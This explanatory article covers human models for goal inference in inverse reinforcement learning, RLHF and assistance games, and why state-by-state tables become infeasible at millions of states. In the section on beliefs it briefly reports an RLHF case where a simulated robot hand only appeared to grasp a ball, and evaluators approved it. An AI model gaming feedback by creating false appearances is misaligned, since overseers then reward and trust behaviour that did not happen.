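# Human models for environments with millions of states

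## What a human model is, and what a state-by-state one contains

A human model is a rule that gives the probability of a person's actions, choices or beliefs, given the situation and the person's goals. Psychologists and economists use such rules to predict behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use them in reverse, to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They need to do this because goals are hard to write down. For example, nobody has a ready formula that scores how well a robot has cleaned a table or scrambled an egg, so engineers let the system learn the goal from what people do or which of two results they prefer. Behaviour is only evidence about goals, so the system needs a human model to specify how the two are connected.

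### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step in an uncertain world. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) includes a toy environment small enough to illustrate every term. It is a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button.

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Here, it consists of the square the hand is in and the square the button is in. Each can be in any of four squares, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. An *action* is something the player can do in one step. The grid allows five actions: move the hand left, right, up or down, or press. Moving into a wall or pressing leaves the state unchanged, but a press counts as pressing the button if the hand and the button are in the same square.

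A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Episodes in the grid last three actions and begin with the hand diagonally opposite the button. The *reward function* scores each step, giving 1 for a press on the button and 0 for anything else, and the *return* is the trajectory's total score. Many authors also discount later rewards, but the grid example does not. Suppose the hand starts top left and the button is bottom right. Moving right, moving down and then pressing earns a return of 1, the most possible in three actions. Moving left, moving down and then pressing earns 0, because the first move hits the wall and the hand ends one square short of the button.

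### Why inferring a goal takes a human model

Write $g$ for a goal, which can be a whole reward function or a label for one. A human model of actions is then the probability $P(a \mid s, g)$ that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the words of Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, it captures "how the human would act if their true objective were g". An observer who sees the action and wants the goal has to turn this around, and Bayes' rule does so in one line:

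$$P(g \mid s, a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\,P(g')}$$

The right-hand side contains only the human model and the prior $P(g)$, which is how plausible each goal was before the observer saw the action. So without a human model, the observer cannot learn anything about the goal from the action.

The hand is again at the top left and the button at the bottom right. The person at the controls wants either to press the button or to rest the hand in the top right corner, and both goals are equally likely at the outset. In one human model, a person who wants the button goes down from here with probability 0.32, and a person who wants the corner does so with probability 0.02. If the person goes down, the probability of the button goal rises from 0.5 to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.02), or about 0.94. Under a different human model, people who want the button nearly always go right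 first, so they also go down with probability 0.02. The same move then leaves the probability of each goal at 0.5.

Over a longer episode, the observer repeats the calculation, using each result as the prior for the next step. Ghose and colleagues run this update on a robot that cooks alongside a person and must guess which of up to 30 meals the person has in mind. People can follow the steps for an omelette in different orders, so the robot stores several policies for each dish and averages their probabilities to get $P(a \mid s, g)$. The method assumes that the list of goals is complete and that nobody switches dishes halfway. As in the grid example, an action is informative only where different goals make different actions likely, so the robot steers the person towards such states.

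### Three methods that depend on one

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), IRL usually assumes that people act to maximise their expected reward, with some noise. This assumption is the human model, which IRL inverts to get from behaviour to reward. Imitation learning doesn't need it, because it copies the link from state to action without assuming that the actions were good. The advantage of inferring a reward function is that it can guide behaviour in situations that the recordings never covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16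 to 24 per cent. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats an IRL problem as incomplete until the researcher specifies a "model of behavior", the relationship between the person's policy and reward that the algorithm must invert. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same policy.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system on a reward function learned from people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers of chat assistants use it widely. In a simple version a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one, and the human model is a formula for that pick. As Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it, the probability of choosing the first trajectory is

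$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(G_1 - G_2)\right)}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Researchers call a person who chooses by this kind of rule Boltzmann-rational. If one trajectory in the grid has a return of 1 and the other 0, the person prefers the first with probability 0.73 when $\beta$ is 1, and 0.95 when $\beta$ is 3. Training searches for the reward function under which the recorded picks are most probable. If the formula is right and the person sees everything, unlimited comparisons fix the return of every trajectory up to a constant. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring RLHF and IRL under one scheme: a comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced.

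An *assistance game* puts the person inside the environment, as one of two players. The person and the assistant share a reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave the idea its best-known formal statement. Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without anyone adding those aims by hand. To plan, the assistant has to predict what the person will do next, under each reward function the person might have and after each action the assistant might take. This requires much more than RLHF's formula for how a person picks one of two options. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. It lists the need for an accurate human model among the main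 reasons assistance games had stayed confined to toy problems. Even an assistant that solves the game perfectly is perfect only for the modelled person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about assistants built on language models, and its experiments deliberately give the assistant a user model that differs from the simulated user it serves.

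### What people do and what they believe

In all three methods, a person can misread the situation. Lang and Forré recall an early RLHF experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had a grip and approved. A human model that takes the true state as its input will treat this approval as evidence that the evaluators like hands to be in front of balls. The approval is evidence that they like grasping if it is attributed to what they believed they saw.

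The remedy is to split the model into two parts. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), one formula gives the probability of a belief $b$ given what the person observes, and another gives the probability of an action given that belief and the goal. An observer can then run the pair backwards and infer goal and belief together. When the state affects the person's action only through the belief, the two parts combine into the plain human model:

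$$P(a \mid s, g) = \sum_b P(b \mid s)\,P(a \mid b, g)$$

A list of what the person does in each state records their actions but not the goals and beliefs behind them. Even an entirely accurate list can leave open whether a strange action came from a strange goal or from a mistake about the state.

The grid shows how much a person's beliefs can differ from the facts. In Lang and Forré's version, an AI system moves the hand and a person judges, looking at the grid from below. The judge sees the columns but not the rows, and sees presses but not movement commands. Suppose the judge sees nothing happen in the first step, then sees the hand move into the button's column, then sees it press. In the first step, the hand either bumped into one of two walls or moved unseen into the button's row. A judge who considers these three possibilities equally likely believes there is a one in three chance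 that the press hit the button. The judge's expected return is therefore 1/3, whether the true return was 1 or 0. A *human belief model* is a formal account of such beliefs.

### A table, or a program that returns its entries

One can specify a human model of actions by writing out every entry or by writing a program that computes each entry when it is needed. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program that implements it. In its example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, the full table has a line for every possible history of what the cleaner has perceived, but three lines of code produce the same behaviour. The cleaner sucks if its square is dirty, and otherwise goes right from the left square and left from the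 right one. Similarly, a five-line calculator program has replaced the printed tables in which engineers and schoolchildren once looked up square roots.

A table and a program that reproduces it give the same answers, but they differ in how much work they take to make and in what they can express. "The person takes a shortest path to the button, then presses, and slips one time in ten" is close to a complete program for the grid, and it covers all 16 states in one sentence. However, it cannot express a habit that its author did not think of. A table can hold any behaviour that depends only on the current state and stays the same over time, which excludes people whose behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that real people often learn as they go, but earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or error-prone people kept the human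 policy fixed.

A *state-level human model* is a human model written as a table with a separate entry for every state. If a person controls the hand and wants to press the button, part of that table might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Hand | Button | Left | Right | Up | Down | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | bottom right | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| top right | bottom right | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
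| bottom left | bottom right | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| bottom right | bottom right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| top left | top left | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| *11 more rows* | | | | | | |

The top row shows a habit: this person goes right first almost twice as often as down, although both routes reach the button equally fast. In the last two written rows, the hand is on the button, but the person presses it a little less dependably in one than in the other. The format doesn't require these rows to agree. Each row is set independently, so the sixteenth could be anything, whatever the other 15 are.

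The table for a single goal has 16 rows of five probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so four of its probabilities determine the fifth, and the table has 16 × 4 = 64 free numbers. Modeling a person who would rather rest the hand in a corner requires another table with another 64, and comparing the two goals with Bayes' rule requires both tables.

An experimenter could estimate all 64 probabilities to within about ten percentage points by watching the person make 100 moves in each of the 16 states, 1,600 in all. But the grid is about as small as an environment can be, and the table grows with the number of states, which can reach millions in other environments.

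## Why the table cannot be filled in

Filling in the whole table is difficult for four reasons. The table has a great many entries. Estimating them requires watching people for a very long time. A learner that infers goals from behaviour may need to see the person act in every state, even in an environment with a simple structure. Calculating the entries from a rule about how people plan would make this observation unnecessary, but it can require more computation than any machine could do. Some of these difficulties are more serious than others, and each has at least a partial remedy.

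### How the number of entries grows

The number of states is the product of the numbers of values that the separate variables can take. The two-by-two grid has 16 states. On a ten-by-ten grid, the hand and the button can each be in any of 100 squares, which makes 10,000 states. A second button raises the number to a million, and a third to 100 million. Even 20 on/off switches have 1,048,576 combined settings, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. In the Minecraft world where Laidlaw and colleagues trained their building assistant, the content of every block position is a separate variable.

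Each goal then needs its own copy of the table. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot considers up to 30 meals, so it would need up to 30 tables. If a person can hold several goals at once, each additional yes-or-no goal doubles the number of tables, so 30 goals would need more than a billion.

One row per state is also not enough if people remember what has happened. Someone who has just bumped into a wall is less likely to try that wall again, even though the bump did not change the state. To record this, the table needs a row for each history after which the person has to act. Episodes in the grid start from one of four states, and each of the five actions has a fixed result, so there are 4 × 5³ = 500 three-step trajectories and 4 × 5²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴, twenty-step ones. The table needs 124 rows for three-step episodes and about 9.5 × 10¹³ for twenty-step episodes, although the grid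 has only 16 states. A table of what the person believes about each trajectory grows in the same way.

Still, a computer can often store a large table. With a million states and ten actions, each row has nine free numbers, so the table for one goal has 9 million. At four bytes each, they take about 36 megabytes, and the tables for thirty goals take about a gigabyte. Even the grid's table of twenty-step histories would take about 1.5 petabytes, which a data centre can hold. The difficulty at a million states is obtaining the numbers to store.

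### The hours of watching

If an observer sees a person act $n$ times in a state, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is largest when $p$ is one half, so with 100 observations it is at most 0.05. For one person with one goal, a million states then require 100 million observations. At ten seconds each, they take a billion seconds, which is about 32 years without a break, or about 139 years at eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

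Accepting less precision would reduce the number of observations needed. A person who always does the same thing in the same state needs only one observation per state, and a million of those take 116 days. But most people are less consistent, and their rare actions can be missed even with 100 observations per state. In the earlier example, a person who wanted the corner moved down with probability 0.02. An action that rare has a 13 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 observations. The observer would then enter a zero in the table, and the first time the person moved down, Bayes' rule would permanently rule out the corner goal. Modellers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every entry, but the estimates for rare actions then depend mostly on the constant they chose.

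Sharing the work among many people is more promising, since a thousand volunteers could produce the billion seconds in 35 working days each. But the resulting table would describe the group. If half the volunteers always go right first and the other half always go down first, the table gives each move a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for every volunteer.

Recordings of everyday behaviour are even easier to collect, and some collections are huge, like the 110 million Google Maps trips that Rawat and Rust mention. But each entry in the table is the probability of an action given a state *and a goal*, and the recordings don't include goals. An experimenter can assign simple goals, for instance by telling volunteers to press the button, but can't assign the goals that an AI system is supposed to infer. If anyone could write those down as instructions, there would be no need to infer them.

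### Learning the goal without the table

Inverse reinforcement learning can do without the table if the learner assumes a simple rule, such as that the person always acts optimally. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, studied how much behaviour the learner must then observe. They call the observed person the expert, as is customary in the field.

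Behaviour alone never singles out one reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert at all. Many theorists therefore try to learn the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\}$$

Here $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ is the expected return of the expert's policy $\pi_E$ under reward function $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under $r$.

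The learner uses two kinds of data. *Expert samples* are observations of what the person does. *Exploration episodes* are runs in which the learner tries actions to find out how the environment responds. With a good simulator, exploration episodes take only computer time, but every expert sample takes some of the person's time.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove that the number of expert samples needed to learn the feasible set grows in proportion to the number of states, even when they make the problem as easy as they can. The learner may choose any state and see what the expert does there, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state. The environment is a *linear MDP*, a Markov decision process in which $d$ known features describe each pair of state and action. The reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these features. In ordinary reinforcement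 learning, this linear structure lets an algorithm handle an enormous number of states, because it only has to learn about the features.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give a proof with a very small construction. Episodes last one step, and in each of $S$ states the expert chooses between two actions. The single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so a linear reward function has only one unknown number, $\theta$, which lies between −1 and 1. The first action gives a reward of $\theta$ in every state, and the second gives a reward of 0.

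Suppose an expert takes the first action in every state. This is optimal whenever $\theta$ is zero or more, so the feasible set is the interval from 0 to 1. Another expert does the same except in one state, where they take the second action. That state requires $\theta$ to be zero or less, and the others require it to be zero or more, so the feasible set shrinks to the single point $\theta = 0$. With a million states, a learner that has seen the first action in 999,999 of them must still check the last one to know whether the feasible set is the interval or the single point.

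The same bound holds for an expert who falls short of the optimum by an amount within a known range. It also holds under several weaker assumptions about the environment that theorists use in place of linearity. At ten seconds per sample, sampling each of a million states once takes 116 days, which a determined team could manage. With 40 switches instead of 20, it takes about 350,000 years.

The dependence on the number of states disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm for this case, and the number of exploration episodes it needs grows with the length of an episode, the number of features and the required precision, but not with $S$. However, knowing the policy in every state means already having the finished table for the person's actual goal. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the dependence on $S$ comes from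 learning the policy. Linear structure lets a learner generalise about the environment from a few states, but the learner can't use it to work out what the person would do in a state where nobody has watched them.

### Accepting rewards that nearly fit

The construction also suggests a way out. The second expert differs from the first in one state out of a million, and it seems odd for so much to hang on that. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli propose to grade reward functions instead of sorting them into those that fit and those that don't. Their measure of how badly a reward function fits is

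$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

which is the return that the expert gives up, by the standards of $r$, in comparison with the best policy. They call it the (non)compatibility of $r$, and the feasible set consists of the reward functions that score zero.

In their example, a person choosing between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup picks the muffin. The person values the muffin at 1, the cake at 0.99 and the soup at −1. A reward function that swaps the first two values is nearly right and scores 0.01. A reward function that gives 1 to the soup and −1 to everything else scores 2. The feasible set excludes both.

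In the construction with two actions, if every state is an equally likely starting point, the expert with one exception gives up $\theta/S$. With a million states this is at most a millionth, so a learner that only has to get the score right to within, say, 0.01 can miss the exceptional state and still meet its target.

CATY-IRL, the algorithm that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli built on this measure, works in two phases. It first explores the environment, without using the expert's data, until it can estimate the best achievable return for any reward function. Then, given a reward function, it averages the return of the expert's recorded trajectories under that function, subtracts this average from its estimate of the best return, and accepts the function if the difference is below a threshold. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. In them, $H$ is the number of steps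 in an episode, $A$ the number of actions, $\epsilon$ the permitted error in the score and $\delta$ the permitted probability of a larger error.

| Environment | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes, for any reward function |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |
| Linear reward only | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |
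| Linear MDP | $\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |

If the reward is linear, the number of demonstrations the person must give does not depend on the number of states $S$, because the expert's average return depends only on $d$ average feature values. The environment's dynamics must also be linear for the number of exploration episodes to be independent of $S$. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without any structure, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer exploration episodes than CATY-IRL.

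Suppose each step earns between −1 and 1 and an episode has 20 steps, so returns lie between −20 and 20. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, about 3,000 recorded episodes are enough to estimate the expert's expected return under one reward function to within 1, with 95 per cent probability, regardless of the number of states. At ten seconds a step, recording these episodes takes about a week, while filling in the table takes 32 years.

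As a result, the learner knows much less. Consider a reward function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the soup and −1 to the cake. It also scores 0.01, because the score depends only on what the person did, and the person ate the muffin. An assistant that maximised it would serve the soup. A learner using the feasible set is also ignorant about options the person never took, but the tolerance makes this worse, because the optimal policy for an accepted reward function can be one the person would hate. A low score also doesn't fill in any row of the table. The 2024 paper has no experiments, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli themselves consider linear MDPs too strong an assumption for many real applications.

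### Calculating the entries

A rule can supply the entries without anyone having to observe people. The usual rule is to calculate how good each action would be for a person with goal $g$ and assume that the person tends to choose the better ones. Calculating how good an action is requires working out what can follow from it, so a computer must solve a planning problem for every candidate goal.

If the person sees the whole state, one such problem is manageable. Dynamic programming starts from the last step and works backwards, so the value of each later state is available when needed. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), the running time grows at most with the fourth power of $K$ when there are at most $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ steps. If each action has only one possible result, as in the grid, much less computation is needed.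 A million states, ten actions and twenty steps require 200 million look-ups, which a computer can do in seconds.

However, inference repeats the planning. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the basic Bayesian version of IRL solves a planning problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times. If nobody can write down how the environment works, the algorithm also has to find good policies by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, show that in the worst case the number of interactions needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, if the environment branches at every step and only one sequence of actions ends in a reward, five actions and twenty steps give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, sequences to try.

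Bajgar, Abate and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by turning the calculation round. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Getting from rewards to these values is the expensive planning problem, but getting from the values to rewards takes one line:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

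Here $s'$ is the next state. The algorithm therefore searches among possible values of $Q^*$, checks them against the person's actions and calculates the reward at the end. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to apply the idea to two Atari games, and its method is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels. So if the person sees everything, the computation is inconvenient but feasible.

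### People who do not see the whole state

Most people see only part of the state, and predicting what a rational person would do with partial information is much harder. This problem is usually modeled as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the planner receives an observation that depends on the hidden state. The best action can depend on everything the planner has seen and done so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The planner can replace the history with a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. But beliefs form a continuum, and the number of sample points needed to cover them with a fine grid grows exponentially with the number of states.

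Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for such a problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly unlimited time. They also showed that, even after unlimited advance computing, a machine with modest time and memory most likely could not carry out the optimal policy as it goes along. Settling for a near-optimal policy does not make the general problem easy either, according to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some near-optimal policies do not even have a reasonably short description.

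The problem becomes easier if observations are informative enough. Golowich and colleagues require that whenever two beliefs about the state differ, the observations they predict differ by at least a fixed fraction of that difference. This can only hold if there are at least as many possible observations as states. Dobson, Jog and Shiu use a weaker condition, *decodability*, which requires that some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is.

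A person who views the grid from below sees only the columns of the hand and the button. This gives four possible observations for 16 states, so the condition of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi fails. But each observation leaves just four possible states, and a random guess among them is right a quarter of the time, so $\rho$ is 1/4. After eleven such guesses, the probability that at least one was right is more than 95 per cent. A planner who knew which guess was right could forget everything before it. Since the planner doesn't know, the algorithm of Dobson and colleagues tracks the probability that each recent guess was the last correct one.

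On a ten-by-ten grid seen from below, each observation leaves 100 possible states, and the planner needs about 300 guesses for the same assurance. The running time is exponential in that number. Even under favourable conditions, the guarantees for both algorithms are *quasipolynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. A million raised to the power of its natural logarithm is about 10⁸³. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi show that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no algorithm for their class of problems can do much better in the worst case. These results help a modeller recognise hopeless problems, but they do not provide a usable method for a million states.

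### Several goals at once

Even when every probability in the model is known, finding the best explanation of a person's actions can be intractable. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) models how people guess each other's goals. The observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally and applies Bayes' rule to what they do. In *Intentional communication* (2011), van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues state the task formally. The input is a network of probabilities linking goals, states and actions over time, plus a sequence of observed states and actions. The output is the most probable combination of goals.

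This task is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on every input. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the practical effect by comparing two running times for an input of size 50. An algorithm that takes $n^2$ operations finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that takes $2^n$ operations needs about 357 years.

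Zeppi and Blokpoel also summarise which restrictions help, based on proofs that Blokpoel and others published in 2013. The task is tractable if each goal has few possible values and either the person has few goals at a time or one combination of goals is far more probable than the rest. It remains intractable with a large number of goals, even if each has few possible values, the observer sees only a few actions and the person has only a few to choose from. Limiting the number of goals instead of the number of values per goal doesn't make it tractable either.

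The cooking robot's problem is easy by this standard, because it has to infer only one goal, the meal, with up to 30 values, and can check them all. If it had to infer a starter, a main course and a dessert from 30 options each, there would be 27,000 combinations, which it could still check. Thirty independent yes-or-no preferences would give about a billion combinations, and each further preference would double that number.

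Working out what a person means can remain intractable even when the person wants to be understood, as in an assistance game. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues analysed this case too. An unambiguous signal is not enough by itself, because the receiver has to weigh it against every combination of other goals the person may be pursuing at the same time. If these other goals are few, either a clear signal or a small number of messages makes the inference tractable. The person has the harder task of choosing actions that achieve their own ends and also convey the message, which requires few goals, few messages and a short sequence of actions to be tractable.

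van Rooij and colleagues argue that many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate, so the usual proposal of settling for approximate answers may not help. Sampling methods often find good answers quickly, but they argue that successful simulations show only that the inputs in those simulations had some helpful property. People guess each other's goals all day without apparent strain, which van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues take as a sign that everyday situations usually meet the conditions for tractability. They propose experiments to test this. For the designer of an assistant, this is a reason to keep the list of candidate goals short, although a short list is more likely to leave out what the person wants.

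### Most states are never visited

People visit very few of the states, but the estimates of human effort so far treat every state alike. A twenty-step episode passes through at most 21 states, so 3,000 episodes cover at most 63,000 of a million. If a person only visits 10,000 states, 100 observations of each take 116 days, instead of 32 years for all million.

Theory partly supports this objection. The analysis in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* only requires the data to contain the states and actions that the expert visits. The lower bound of Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli still holds, but only because every state in their construction is a possible starting point. Swamy and colleagues also reduce computation by starting the learner's practice runs in states from the expert's recordings. The number of interactions in each round then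 grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the episode.

But visits are very uneven. It takes about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a state that turns up in one episode out of 10,000, and mistakes would do the most harm in some of these rare states. A small early error can also lead a learner to states that the person never visited. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues show that this can make the learner's shortfall grow with the square of the episode's length if it relies only on starting points from the recordings.

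Which states people visit depends on their goals and on who else is acting. Recordings of people who want the button contain few of the states that people who want the corner would reach, but comparing the two goals requires a table for each. An assistant also changes the situation by helping. For example, a builder who has always worked alone has never had to continue a wall that somebody else half finished. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues note that their method learns only where there are data. They recommend adding data from other sources, because it is most important to know how uncertain the estimate is in the states that the expert did not cover.

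### Real environments have structure

The other general objection is that people don't treat a million states as a million unrelated facts. Rooms have walls, objects stay where people put them, and most of the 20 switches have nothing to do with each other, so a good description of the environment can be very short even with a million states.

A short description does not necessarily make planning easier. Mundhenk and colleagues, in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), show that if the description is very compact, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length. Their proof does not rest on a conjecture. Twenty on/off switches take 20 lines to list but have about a million combined states, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states may be extremely slow relative to the length of the list.

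A further gap for human models is that structure in the environment does not imply structure in the person, which the lower bound for linear MDPs makes precise. In the earlier table, knowing everything about the grid would not have predicted the person's habit of going right first. To need fewer observations, a modeller has to assume something about the person, for example that they behave similarly in states that look similar to them, or that they choose actions for their consequences.

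The data cannot always reveal which assumption is right. *How hard is cognitive science?* examines an idealised version of this problem, in which a scientist observes a system's behaviour and looks for a process that could have produced it. The task is intractable at every level of explanation the paper considers, and at some it is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in general, however long it runs. These results, too, are about the general case. A modeller can avoid them by considering only a narrow range of processes, but has to choose that range before seeing the data.

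## Grouping states that need not be told apart

A modeller can start with the modest assumption that most differences between states don't matter to the person. Someone who wants to press a button, for example, does not care whether the hall light is on. A *state abstraction* is a map that sends many states to the same group. The human model treats each group as a single state, so it needs only one row per group. In the environment with 20 on/off switches and about a million states, if only three switches matter, the map can ignore the other 17, which leaves eight groups of 131,072 states each. At the same rate of observation as before, filling in the table takes a little over two hours instead of 32 years, but it is hard to decide which states to merge.

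### When two states count as the same

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the merging rules that earlier researchers had used into five types, of which three matter most here. The strictest merges two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if they have the same rewards and transitions. For every action $a$ and every group $x$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in x} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in x} T(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

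where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The two states can lead to different next states, as long as they lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. A looser rule requires only the same optimal action values, $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. The loosest of the three requires only that the same action is optimal in both states.

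States with the same rewards and transitions also have the same optimal action values and the same optimal action, according to *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024). The reverse is not true. For example, pressing a button might give a reward of 1 immediately in one state and one step later in another. Without discounting, pressing has the same value in both states, although their rewards differ. If pressing is the best action in two states but earns 1 in one and 100 in the other, the states share only their optimal action.

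Looser rules for grouping states produce fewer groups but discard more information. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates a theorem of Li and colleagues about Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. If merged states have the same optimal action values, and the learner tries every action in every state often enough, Q-learning still finds the optimal policy. Merging by optimal action alone gives no such guarantee. If it merges a state with a reward of 1 and a state with a reward of 100, both get the same value, so a planner can't tell which to head for.

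### Similar but not identical states

In realistic environments, hardly any two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore studied what happens when a planner merges states that are nearly the same. If the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, then in every state $s$

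$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from $s$. The planner finds the best policy for the simplified environment, in which each group is one state, and $V^{\phi}(s)$ is that policy's expected return from $s$ in the real environment. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

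The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the bound depends strongly on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible return is 10, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 limits the loss to 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100, but the same $\varepsilon$ only limits the loss to 200, so the bound guarantees nothing.

For a human model, predicting actions is more important than earning a high return, and merging states with similar optimal action values helps with both. Suppose a person chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$, with $\beta = 3$. If each action's $Q^*$ differs by at most 0.01 between two states, its probability differs by at most about 6 per cent in relative terms.

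The drawback is that the modeller needs $Q^*$ to form the groups, and so has to solve the planning problem for each goal before simplifying it. Comparing rewards and transition probabilities directly would avoid this, but the bound Abel and colleagues prove for that kind of merging grows with the number of states. With a million states and $\gamma = 0.9$, merged states have to agree to within about six billionths before the bound guarantees anything. Both bounds are worst-case, so a cruder grouping may still work well, but the modeller has to test it.

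### Turning the grid around

Symmetry can group states exactly without any planning. Rotating the two-by-two grid by a quarter turn or reflecting it changes how the grid looks but not the task. Lang and Forré assume that a person judging the hand's behaviour doesn't care about the grid's orientation, which later helps them remove an ambiguity about the person's values. Treating rotated and reflected versions as equivalent then reduces the 16 states to three classes and the 80 state-action pairs to 11.

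| Position of the hand | States | State-action pairs | Kinds of action that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the button | 4 | 20 | press; move off the button; bump into a wall | 3 |
| Beside the button | 8 | 40 | press; move onto the button; move to the diagonal square; bump into the wall opposite the button; bump into the other wall | 5 |
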